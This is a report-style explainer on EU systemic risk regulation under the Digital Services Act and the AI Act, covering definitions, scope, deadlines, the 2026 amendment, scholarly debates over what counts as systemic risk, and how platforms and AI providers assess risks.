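# Systemic risk management frameworks applied to high-risk AI systems

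## The two laws and the terms they use

Systemic risk management is a way of regulating companies whose products or services can harm society at large. It requires them to look for the harms they may cause, reduce them, and answer for the result to auditors or public authorities. The European Union wrote this method into the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which covers online platforms, and reused much of it in the AI Act of 2024 for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These rules work differently and come from the law on the safety of products like medical devices.

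### The Digital Services Act

The DSA applies to online services in general, but its duties on systemic risk apply only to very large platforms, including search engines. To be in this group, a service must have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties start only when the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the service.

Designation brings several duties, according to the CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute. Under Article 34, the company must assess harms ranging from the spread of illegal content to damage to elections, public health and minors, and examine how its own design, including its recommendation and moderation algorithms, contributes to them. Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective countermeasures. Article 37 requires a yearly independent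 audit, and Article 41 requires internal compliance officers to oversee the daily work.

### The AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's glossary, defines two terms used throughout this report. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its professional work. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

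The other pair of terms is *model* and *system*. A general-purpose AI model, such as one in OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many applications. A system is the working application, such as a chatbot or the CV-sorting tool, that takes inputs and produces predictions, content or decisions.

The Act treats systems and models separately, partly because of how it was drafted. The Commission's 2021 proposal graded AI by the risk it poses, from unacceptable through high to limited. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. According to the same timeline, the resulting Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. The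 European Union amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

**Models.** All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, but the systemic-risk duties apply only to providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need just under twelve days of continuous running to do that many. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a panel of scientific advisers can prompt it to do so. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks,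 report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

**High-risk systems, by use.** A system can be high-risk because of what it is for. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) groups them under eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
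- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk AI systems, including software that scores exams and credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed areas can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider itself decides whether this exception applies, documents its assessment before the system goes on sale, and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

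An AI system can also be classed as high-risk based on existing product safety law. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Software that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An outside assessment that product law requires for an unrelated reason, such as radio interference, no longer counts toward high-risk status. The amendment also took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Machine makers will instead meet matching requirements that the Commission still has to write under the EU's machinery regulation.

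### Three regimes side by side

"High-risk" and "systemic risk" belong to separate parts of the Act, though readers often take them for two grades on one scale. Articles 51 to 55, on models, resemble the DSA in requiring a company with great reach or capability to look for broad, loosely bounded harms, act on them, and answer to the Commission. Articles 8 to 15, on high-risk systems, set requirements that a provider must meet before selling a system, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The provider shows compliance through a conformity assessment, as a maker of medical devices does, and then applies the CE marking found on other goods sold in Europe.

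A company's size has little effect on whether the high-risk rules apply to it. A start-up with three customers is the provider of a high-risk system if its software ranks job applicants. The developer of a leading model can have systemic-risk duties even if it never sells a high-risk system.

Both regimes can also cover a single application. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model, and the model is powerful enough to be classified as having systemic risk. The model's provider must then meet the duties in Article 55 for the model, and the recruitment firm must meet those in Articles 8 to 15 for the tool. Neither assessment replaces the other. The firm would struggle to meet its duties without information about the model, so Article 25, as amended, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs.

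| | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act: high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main articles** | 34 and 35 | 51 to 55 | 8 to 15 |
| **Trigger** | At least 45 million average monthly EU users, plus designation by the Commission | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 training operations; or designation by the Commission | A use on the Annex III list, or a safety role in a regulated product |
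| **Unit assessed** | The service, including its design and algorithms | The model | The system, for its intended purpose |
| **Who assesses** | The platform | The model's provider | The system's provider |
| **Who checks** | An independent auditor, every year | The AI Office, part of the Commission; no yearly outside audit | The provider itself for most Annex III uses; a notified body (an authorised independent assessor) for some biometric systems and some products |
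| **Who enforces** | The Commission | The Commission, through the AI Office | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| **Applies** | Already | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |

The 2026 amendment moved part of the enforcement of the high-risk rules from national authorities to the European Union's AI Office. The AI Office now has sole authority over a system when the same corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Other authorities remain responsible for several fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office also has sole authority over AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. In both cases, its authority covers the provider and any deployer in the same group.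 An unrelated employer that uses such a system still answers to the national authority.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to consider both probability and severity too. The AI Act's definition does not specify how to combine them. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of harming 10,000 people and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harming a million both average 100 people harmed, but a regulator might reasonably worry far more about the second. "Systemic risk" means something different in each law, and lawyers dispute both meanings.

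Risk managers also distinguish risk before safeguards from risk after them. Take an imaginary CV-sorting tool that learned from a company's past hiring:

- *Inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguard: left alone, the tool marks down 8 in every 100 qualified women.
- *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards: once the provider has corrected the training data and a recruiter reads every rejected application, 1 in 100 still loses out.

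Article 3 defines neither term, although Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge the residual risk acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, analyses the Act's logic using residual harm, risk and reasonableness. The residual risk figure in the example is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on recruiters actually reading the rejected applications, and the provider who must judge the risk does not employ them.

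### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. A further ban, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement, including the Commission's power to fine providers, began on 2 August 2026.

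The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the developer of a leading model already answers to the AI Office, but a firm that sells CV-sorting software has no duties yet under Articles 8 to 15.

The European Union said it delayed the requirements mainly because the technical standards describing how providers can comply were late, after the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines. It also said that many member states had not set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. Under the old date, companies would have had to meet requirements without an agreed way of doing so and, in some countries, with nobody to supervise them.

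In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and gave the EU more time. Her view of the changes is largely right for the Annex III uses, where the requirements are almost the same as before. It is less true of products, where the amendment changed which systems fall under the rules. More changes may follow for products, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act's requirements can no longer apply.

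The Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative source. The European Parliament (2026) also gives 16 June, but the research service's timeline says both institutions adopted the amendment on 29 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

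The new dates also affect which systems the rules will cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without new certification. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. For all other systems, the delay gives providers sixteen more months to qualify for the exemption.

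## How systemic risk moved from finance to platforms to AI

The term *systemic risk* comes from the study of banks, where its meaning is fairly settled. The EU later used it in the Digital Services Act and then in the AI Act. Neither law makes clear which system is at risk or when, so companies and the Commission have to work out much of that themselves.

### Cascading failure among banks

A bank that fails can bring down the banks that lent to it. Suppose bank A owes 50 million euros to bank B, which has 40 million in capital to absorb losses. If A collapses and repays nothing, B becomes insolvent too, even if it was careful with every other loan, and cannot repay bank C.

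Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace how systemic risk became a legal term. Economists studied the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures spread across the financial system. In 2003 George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott gave one of the most cited definitions: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz put more emphasis on the chain of losses that one event sets off among connected institutions or markets.

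EU lawmakers used the idea of systemic risk in a 1998 directive on payment and securities settlement systems. After the 2008 financial crisis, they set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole. Its founding regulation of 2010 defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". This definition identifies both the system at risk and what its disruption would harm. Supervisors can also measure much of what matters, such as how much capital a bank holds and how much it owes. Still, Palumbo (2026) notes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the term proved very hard to define for banking supervision.

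### A list in place of a definition

The DSA does not define systemic risk. Article 34 instead names four areas that every very large platform must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

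The list is not exhaustive, so a platform may also have to assess other systemic risks. Some scholars argue that these include damage to the climate.

In banking, systemic risk threatens the financial system. Article 34 uses "systems" to mean the platform's own technology, such as its algorithms, and does not name the system in society that is at risk. Palumbo therefore distinguishes between risks *from* a system and risks *to* a system. If a risk only has to come from the platform's systems, a systemic risk is an ordinary risk, such as a breach of someone's privacy, that spreads through a very large service. If the risk must threaten something in society, such as public debate, the platform also has to look for damage that no single user could complain about.

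The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works on extremism and disinformation, includes a case study of "asymmetric amplification" in *Bridging policy and research under the DSA*. Asymmetric amplification occurs when a ranking algorithm shows some political content more than a neutral or alternative baseline would. A user who sees somewhat more of one party's posts has probably lost no legal right, but the effect across a whole electorate could be large. Experts still disagree on whether the DSA covers asymmetric amplification.

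Palumbo argues that systemic risk includes both kinds. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles, describe large-scale harm to systems that society depends on. A separate legal category would also be pointless if only the origin mattered, because any competent risk assessment already considers how a harm spreads through a product. This inference from the law's structure is reasonable, though Palumbo accepts that other interpretations are plausible. Fundamental rights are the hardest case because they belong to individuals, and the DSA does not say how many violations, or of what kind, make individual harm systemic.

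### Article 3(65) of the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and their customers.

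| Article 3(65) of the AI Act | Counterpart in the DSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models | Risk from the design, functioning or use of a service | New condition |
| "Significant impact on the Union market" | Risk "in the Union" | Narrower, at least in its wording |
| The models' reach | Number of users, which decides which platforms have the duties | Now part of the definition of the risk |
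| "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | "Actual or foreseeable negative effects" | Almost the same; "reasonably" is new |
| Public health, public security, fundamental rights | Public health, public security, fundamental rights | Same |
| Safety, society as a whole | Not on the list | New |
| Not on the list | Illegal content, civic discourse, elections, gender-based violence, minors, physical and mental well-being | Gone as named items |
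| Spread "at scale across the value chain" | "Rapid and wide" spread, in a recital | Spread through products instead of among users |

The AI Act's list omits civic discourse and elections, but they can still count as harms to "society as a whole", a phrase so broad that Palumbo considers this list open in practice too. The omission still matters, because a platform must address elections in its assessment, where Article 34 of the Digital Services Act names them, whereas a model provider must first decide that they belong in its own.

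Risks spread differently through AI models than through platforms, where harmful posts pass from user to user. A flaw in a model spreads to the products other companies build with it, so the same bias could turn up in a bank's chatbot and a recruiter's CV-sorting tool. A model's provider can therefore create systemic risk with only a few direct customers.

Lawyers disagree more about the words "Union market". The phrase resembles wording in the 2010 banking regulation, and the DSA's list has no similar limit. Hacker and colleagues want the condition deleted, arguing that discrimination is primarily an attack on people's dignity and that its effect on markets may be indirect. Until then, they would read "market" broadly, as a space that law creates and that includes fundamental rights. Palumbo doubts that the wording makes any real difference, because both laws rest on Article 114 of the EU's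 founding treaty, which lets the EU remove obstacles to its internal market. On either view, serious harm to fundamental rights can count, but a provider could still argue for leaving such a harm out of its assessment on the grounds that the harm had no significant effect on the market.

Article 3(65) also leaves unclear which models the duties apply to. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities appear to be enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a systemic risk, since otherwise a highly capable model would count as systemically risky even with near-perfect safeguards. Their reading fits the purpose of the rules better than it fits the wording of Article 51.

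### What "specific" means

The biggest departure from the DSA is the condition that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read this condition.

If specificity depends on the kind of harm, a risk is specific when less advanced models do not present that kind of harm at all. Very few risks would qualify. Cyberattacks and disinformation would be excluded because older models can already help with both.

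A risk can be specific to the most advanced models because of its level. Less advanced models may present the same kind of harm, but the risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced ones. For example, if an older model raises an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and the newest model raises it to 50 in 1,000, the risk is specific to the newest model. A risk that is equally high in old and new models does not qualify, however serious it is.

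A systemic risk defined **by presence** need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text and generating images would qualify, so this definition would cover a much wider set of harms, including discrimination and false statements.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the reading by presence but conclude that the reading by level is correct. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which can rise by degrees, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. The AI Office's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models. Article 51's use of benchmarks and computing power to identify these capabilities would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

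They think the resulting law is mistaken. In finance, systemic risk depends on how institutions interact, and a bank does not have to be advanced to start a cascade. Image models well behind the leading ones have produced fake nude pictures of real people. Because the law compares models with the most advanced ones, an older model can lose its classification when better models appear, even though the same people use it in the same way and its risks have not changed. By contrast, a very large platform keeps its duties as long as it keeps its users and designation, however old its technology.

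### A broader definition and two test cases

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for systemic risk: the scale and scope of the expected damage, whether the harm to a group exceeds the sum of the harms to its members, whether the damage may be irreversible, and how complex the system is. Complexity matters because a failure in a closely connected system can spread in ways nobody fully predicts.

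They also describe four levels at which AI can create such a risk:

- *A single model.* Hundreds of applications depend on one model, so its biases appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- *Several models.* Institutions use models with similar designs or training data, which then fail together. Trading systems might all sell during the same crisis, for example.
- *A model and a platform.* A platform spreads a model's harmful output, as X did with sexualised images from the chatbot Grok.
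- *A model and an institution.* A public body builds a model into its decisions. Predictive policing software that learned from biased records can keep directing officers to the same neighbourhoods.

The risk of many models failing together most closely resembles the original idea of systemic risk in banking, but Article 3(65) covers it poorly. A dozen mediocre credit-scoring models with the same flaw could prevent more people from borrowing than one very capable model would, yet none would have the high-impact capabilities that the article's definition requires.

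The DSA explicitly covers discrimination. Under the AI Act, whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk depends on whether the risk is higher in the most advanced models, and the evidence that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Larger models trained with human or AI feedback show less of some explicit biases, but implicit bias, such as associating a group with certain jobs, seems to increase with model size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that discrimination qualifies, largely because people use and trust the most advanced models more widely. They also find that it affects the market, since biased hiring tools match workers to the wrong jobs and biased credit scores keep some groups from borrowing.

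A hallucination is false or misleading output that a model presents as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite one study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the drop matters because a risk that falls as models improve is hard to call specific to the most capable models. A provider might still have to count hallucination as a systemic risk if the remaining errors did more damage. Suppose an older model gives 30 wrong answers in 100, and readers act on three of them. A newer model gives only 10 wrong answers in 100, but they are so convincing that readers act on four. Hacker and colleagues call this argument "a narrow road" to including hallucination.

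They treat discrimination and hallucination somewhat inconsistently. They count discrimination as a systemic risk partly because the most advanced models are more widely used, but wider use would increase the harm from hallucination just as much. It is also doubtful that wide use makes a risk specific to a model's *capabilities*, since a company can get a mediocre model widely used by building it into a phone. If wide use does not count, the case for including discrimination under Article 3(65) is weaker than they suggest.

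The DSA covers hallucinations about elections or individuals, but only where a very large platform or search engine has built generative AI into its service. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to consider hallucinations under Article 9 of the AI Act, but many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk. The provider of a chatbot outside both groups therefore has no specific duty to assess hallucination as a societal risk, even if the chatbot misleads many people.

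Hacker and colleagues would count hallucination as systemic under their criteria once it damages society's sources of information at scale. They would not count an isolated case, however severe, such as ChatGPT's false statement linking a Norwegian man to child murder. Their other two test cases, discrimination at scale and environmental damage, also qualify. The criteria separate isolated harms from widespread ones, but all three widespread harms qualify, so the criteria give little indication of which large-scale harms would not. None of the four criteria has a threshold.

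The conclusion that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act is convincing on coverage. The DSA expressly includes discrimination, sets no market condition, and does not depend on how advanced a service is. This advantage comes from the breadth of Article 34, which also leaves the article's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

### The case for a narrow definition

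Supporters of a narrower definition can point to the severity of harms such as an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions of people and which nobody could reverse. The AI Office has limited expertise and good reason to apply it to such dangers first. Comparing a new model with older ones also makes some sense. If a freely available older model already gives an attacker the same help, restricting the newest one achieves little, but a provider can do a great deal about abilities that its model is the first to offer.

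During the drafting of the Code of Practice, participants disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to others, such as those to fundamental rights. A wider scope would also have made providers' duties less certain and the cost of meeting them harder to calculate. The final Code specifies a short list of risks, mostly extreme ones. Other rules can deal with some of the rest, often at a more suitable point in the supply chain. For example, whether a CV-sorting tool discriminates depends heavily on the tool and how an employer uses it, which the model's provider may know little about. The high-risk rules cover such tools, but only from December 2027.

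Hacker and colleagues agree that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models to spare small companies, draw a clear line or focus enforcement. But they object to putting these limits into the definition of systemic risk. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which models the duties cover. Providers would know as clearly as they do now whether the duties apply to their models, but they would have more kinds of risk to assess. The proposal therefore addresses the concern about who is covered better than the concern about cost.

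Lawyers can read the central condition of Article 3(65) in three ways, which weakens the argument that the article provides legal certainty. Most of the certainty comes from the computing threshold and the Code's list. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible and unclear category, instead of resolving it.

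### Nobody agrees when society is at risk

In a 2025 paper that Palumbo discusses, Michele Loi and colleagues point out that there is no unified theory of systemic risk for society as an interconnected system. A better definition of systemic risk would not fill this gap. A supervisor can establish that a bank owes more than it owns, but there is no similar test for whether civic discourse has failed or how close it is to failing.

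Loi and colleagues also describe what they call a convergence problem. Researchers from different disciplines can study the same platform properly and reach incompatible results. A computer scientist might measure bias in how posts are ranked, while a social scientist measures changes in political attitudes and a lawyer looks for violations of rights. Regulators and platforms have no principled way to decide which result to accept.

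Somebody still has to decide. Under both laws that is first of all the company, with the Commission supervising it.

### Companies as regulators

Palumbo sees the DSA and AI Act regimes as a single regulatory approach. Correia de Carvalho (2025), in *It will be what we want it to be*, likewise treats the two laws as the basis of one risk-based approach to the AI systems of large platforms. Palumbo's claim is stronger for how companies and the Commission share the work than for how the laws define systemic risk. Palumbo compares the interests the definitions protect, their geographical scope and how risks spread, but gives little attention to the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues consider a central flaw.

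According to Palumbo, this approach is distinctive partly because of the values at stake. Other EU laws, including the data protection regulation, also make companies assess risks to fundamental rights, but courts and legislators have long worked out what those rights mean. Civic discourse and public security are vaguer and more politically contested, so a company assessing risks to civic discourse has to decide what healthy public debate looks like.

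A company's decisions about risk can also restrict other people's rights. Suppose users share false but legal claims about a candidate. If the platform concludes that the claims threaten an election and its algorithm shows them to fewer people, the justification for limiting the users' freedom of expression comes almost entirely from the company's own risk assessment. Similarly, a provider that trains its model to refuse questions about viruses, to reduce the risk of biological weapons, also limits what a biology student can learn from it.

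The Commission influences these decisions through guidance, informal talks and the threat of enforcement, and outsiders may be unable to tell which choices were the company's own. Palumbo calls the companies' power "quasi-regulatory", because EU law normally reserves this kind of discretion for the legislature and the executive.

The extent of this power is open to dispute. The legal scholar Martin Husovec argues that Articles 34 and 35 create only a limited form of risk management and do not let the Commission demand new restrictions on legal content. No European court had confirmed the wider reading when Palumbo wrote. Platforms may restrict such content anyway, and the reports of major platforms, including Meta's 2024 report on Facebook, already list such restrictions among their safeguards.

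### The legitimacy objection

*Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) turns the concern about this power into a constitutional argument. Under a line of cases that began with *Meroni* in 1958, the EU legislature may delegate clearly defined powers but must make political choices itself, such as settling controversial conflicts between interests and setting the basis for serious restrictions on fundamental rights. In a 2012 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature had to decide what powers coast guards would have over people they intercept at sea. Palumbo argues that systemic risk management delegates such choices. The argument is plausible but untested, since the cases concerned other kinds of power and Palumbo applies them by analogy.

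Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar cited by both Palumbo and Hacker et al., objects that risk management makes political decisions look like technical work. Turning broad values into specific safeguards always involves value judgments and struggles for power. Under risk management, a question such as how much free speech to give up to protect children becomes a task for a compliance department, which chooses a measure, documents it and passes it to an auditor. People who disagree then have to challenge the assessment in the language of risk, which favours those with money and technical expertise. The procedure also limits which questions come up. Each platform assesses only its own service, so no company has to consider what happens when all the large platforms ban the same material. A company is also unlikely to report that its basic business model is the problem.

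Giving the decisions to the Commission would not solve this. Eder (2024) argues in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that public authorities should not set detailed standards for online speech, because freedom of expression binds them directly. He does not trust the platforms to set the standards either, since they exist to make a profit, and he doubts that auditors have the expertise or legitimacy to do so.

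Eder's answer is a yearly procedure he calls a "virtuous loop". Platforms consult civil society organisations, assess their risks and choose safeguards. The Commission, the board of national regulators and the auditors review the results. The Commission and the board then publish guidance and best practices, which the platforms must take into account the following year. Over several rounds, civil society would refine the standards without any single body having to define healthy public debate in advance. In response to the common complaint that companies choose whom to consult and then ignore the answers, Eder argues that the DSA could make consultation mandatory and press platforms to account for the positions they hear. He also suggests social media councils, which would bring different groups together and turn their views into workable proposals.

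This is a good reply to the charge that only companies can shape the standards, but its legal basis is weak. Civil society's role appears only in a recital, as Eder acknowledges, and recitals do not create duties on their own. The reply is also less effective against the constitutional objection, because neither civil society groups nor the Commission is the EU legislature.

The first platforms had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023, so there has been time for four yearly rounds, but progress on shared standards has been slow. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which offers a toolkit for assessing effects on fundamental rights, still describes methodological frameworks for systemic risk as missing. ISD's research agenda is the sort of contribution Eder hoped for, because it proposes specific indicators of when unequal amplification may become systemic, though neither the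 platforms nor the Commission is required to use them.

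## How companies identify and rate the risks

EU law leaves companies to do most of the work of finding risks and judging how likely and how serious they are. A platform starts with the areas of society it might harm. The provider of a high-risk AI system starts with the system's purpose, and the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk starts mostly with what the model can do.

### Platforms: the whole service, every year

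Article 34 of the DSA covers risks that come from a service's design, from how it functions and from what people do with it. The law's full text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires an assessment specific to the service and proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The platform works through the article's four risk areas, from illegal content to health and the protection of minors. In each area it must examine how parts of its own service raise or lower the risk:

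- recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and other algorithms
- content moderation
- terms and conditions, and how the company enforces them
- the selection and display of advertisements
- the company's use of data

It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages.

These factors often combine. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, gives examples in its second annual overview of systemic risks. Drug sellers on social media use slang and emojis that moderators miss. On marketplaces, banned sellers return under new names, and generative AI lets them produce convincing fake reviews in bulk. The Board also points to the business model, because a company that earns more when people stay longer may choose designs that increase the risks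 to minors.

Under a recital, platforms should base their assessments on the best available scientific information and test their assumptions with the people most affected, for instance through surveys and focus groups. Platforms then report the results to the Commission and the national regulator, and publish a version later.

The first assessment is due four months after designation, and the platform must repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before launching any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Article 34 does not define "critical", so the platform is the first to judge whether an impact qualifies. A European Commission summary of the duty omits "critical" and refers to any function likely to have an impact, which would cover many more launches.

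Companies also differ in how they report changes to their rules. According to Bernard's *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (2025), Meta said in its 2025 reports that it had assessed the risks before relaxing its hate speech policy early that year. Google did not mention in its report that YouTube had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy, although platforms must examine their terms and conditions when they assess risks.

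### High-risk systems: the intended purpose and its misuse

Article 9 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process, from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for products. The article, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, sets out four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose.
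2. Estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks of intended use.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of the CV-sorting tool might sell it to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. If the tool marks down women, that is a risk of intended use. A busy recruiter may also let it reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications, which is misuse that any provider could foresee. A year later, the provider may learn from customer data that the tool also gives low scores to people who took time off to care for relatives, which nobody had thought to test.

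The fourth step refers only to risks identified in intended use, so a provider could argue that it must evaluate the recruiter's shortcut but need not act on it. The recital on risk management, reproduced on a Future of Life Institute page, covers foreseeable misuse and the system's interaction with its surroundings. The recital is the better guide to what lawmakers wanted, but it is not binding. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers adequate technical information. Article 34 sets no such limit for platforms.

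Providers must test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. The maker of a tool that scores CVs could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one carries a woman's name and the other a man's. If the limit is 10 pairs in which the woman scores lower and the test finds 30, the tool fails. This is firmer evidence than a risk rating of "medium", but the provider picks both the test and the limit. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the risk management process to continue, with regular reviews, for as long as the system is in use, but it sets no yearly date for repeating the work.

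Some deployers must make an assessment of their own. Under Article 27, which will apply from December 2027, a fundamental rights impact assessment is compulsory for public bodies, for private companies that provide public services, and for anyone using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

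- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific harms they face
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases but must update it when the facts change. Article 27 does not require the deployer to rate probability or severity.

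A city council that uses the CV tool would therefore have to make this assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool would not, even if it hires ten times as many people. For the supermarket, the provider's assessment under Article 9 has to cover the risk to applicants, though the provider may know little about who applies or how rushed the recruiters are.

### General-purpose models: from capabilities to an estimate

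Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess those risks but gives little detail. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts appointed by the Commission, provides that detail. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it meets Article 55. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

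A provider that signs the Code identifies risks in two ways. It compiles its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. It must also assess four specified risks in every case, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code, sets out as follows:

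- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging, for example by helping an amateur to produce a pathogen.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

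Discrimination and risks to privacy and the environment are among the examples for the provider's own list. A provider must consider them but can conclude that they are not systemic, for example because they are not specific to the most advanced models. It cannot exclude any of the four specified risks in this way.

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and tests the model. The tests include question sets, red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The provider then maps how the model's abilities could lead to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

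Suppose criminal groups attempt 50 attacks a year on hospital networks, and 2% succeed. Tests suggest that a new model would raise the success rate to 6%. The expected number of successful attacks would then rise from one a year to three, and if each costs 5 million euros, the expected annual damage would rise from 5 million to 15 million euros. The model evaluation provides evidence only for the 6% success rate. The number of attempts comes from crime statistics and guesswork. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 200 a year, the expected number of successful attacks at that rate would range from 1.2 to 12.

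Under the Code, companies can express the final risk estimate in almost any form, such as a word ("moderate"), a matrix entry ("unlikely" and "high"), or a range of percentages and euros. They include it in a Model Report for the AI Office, along with the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

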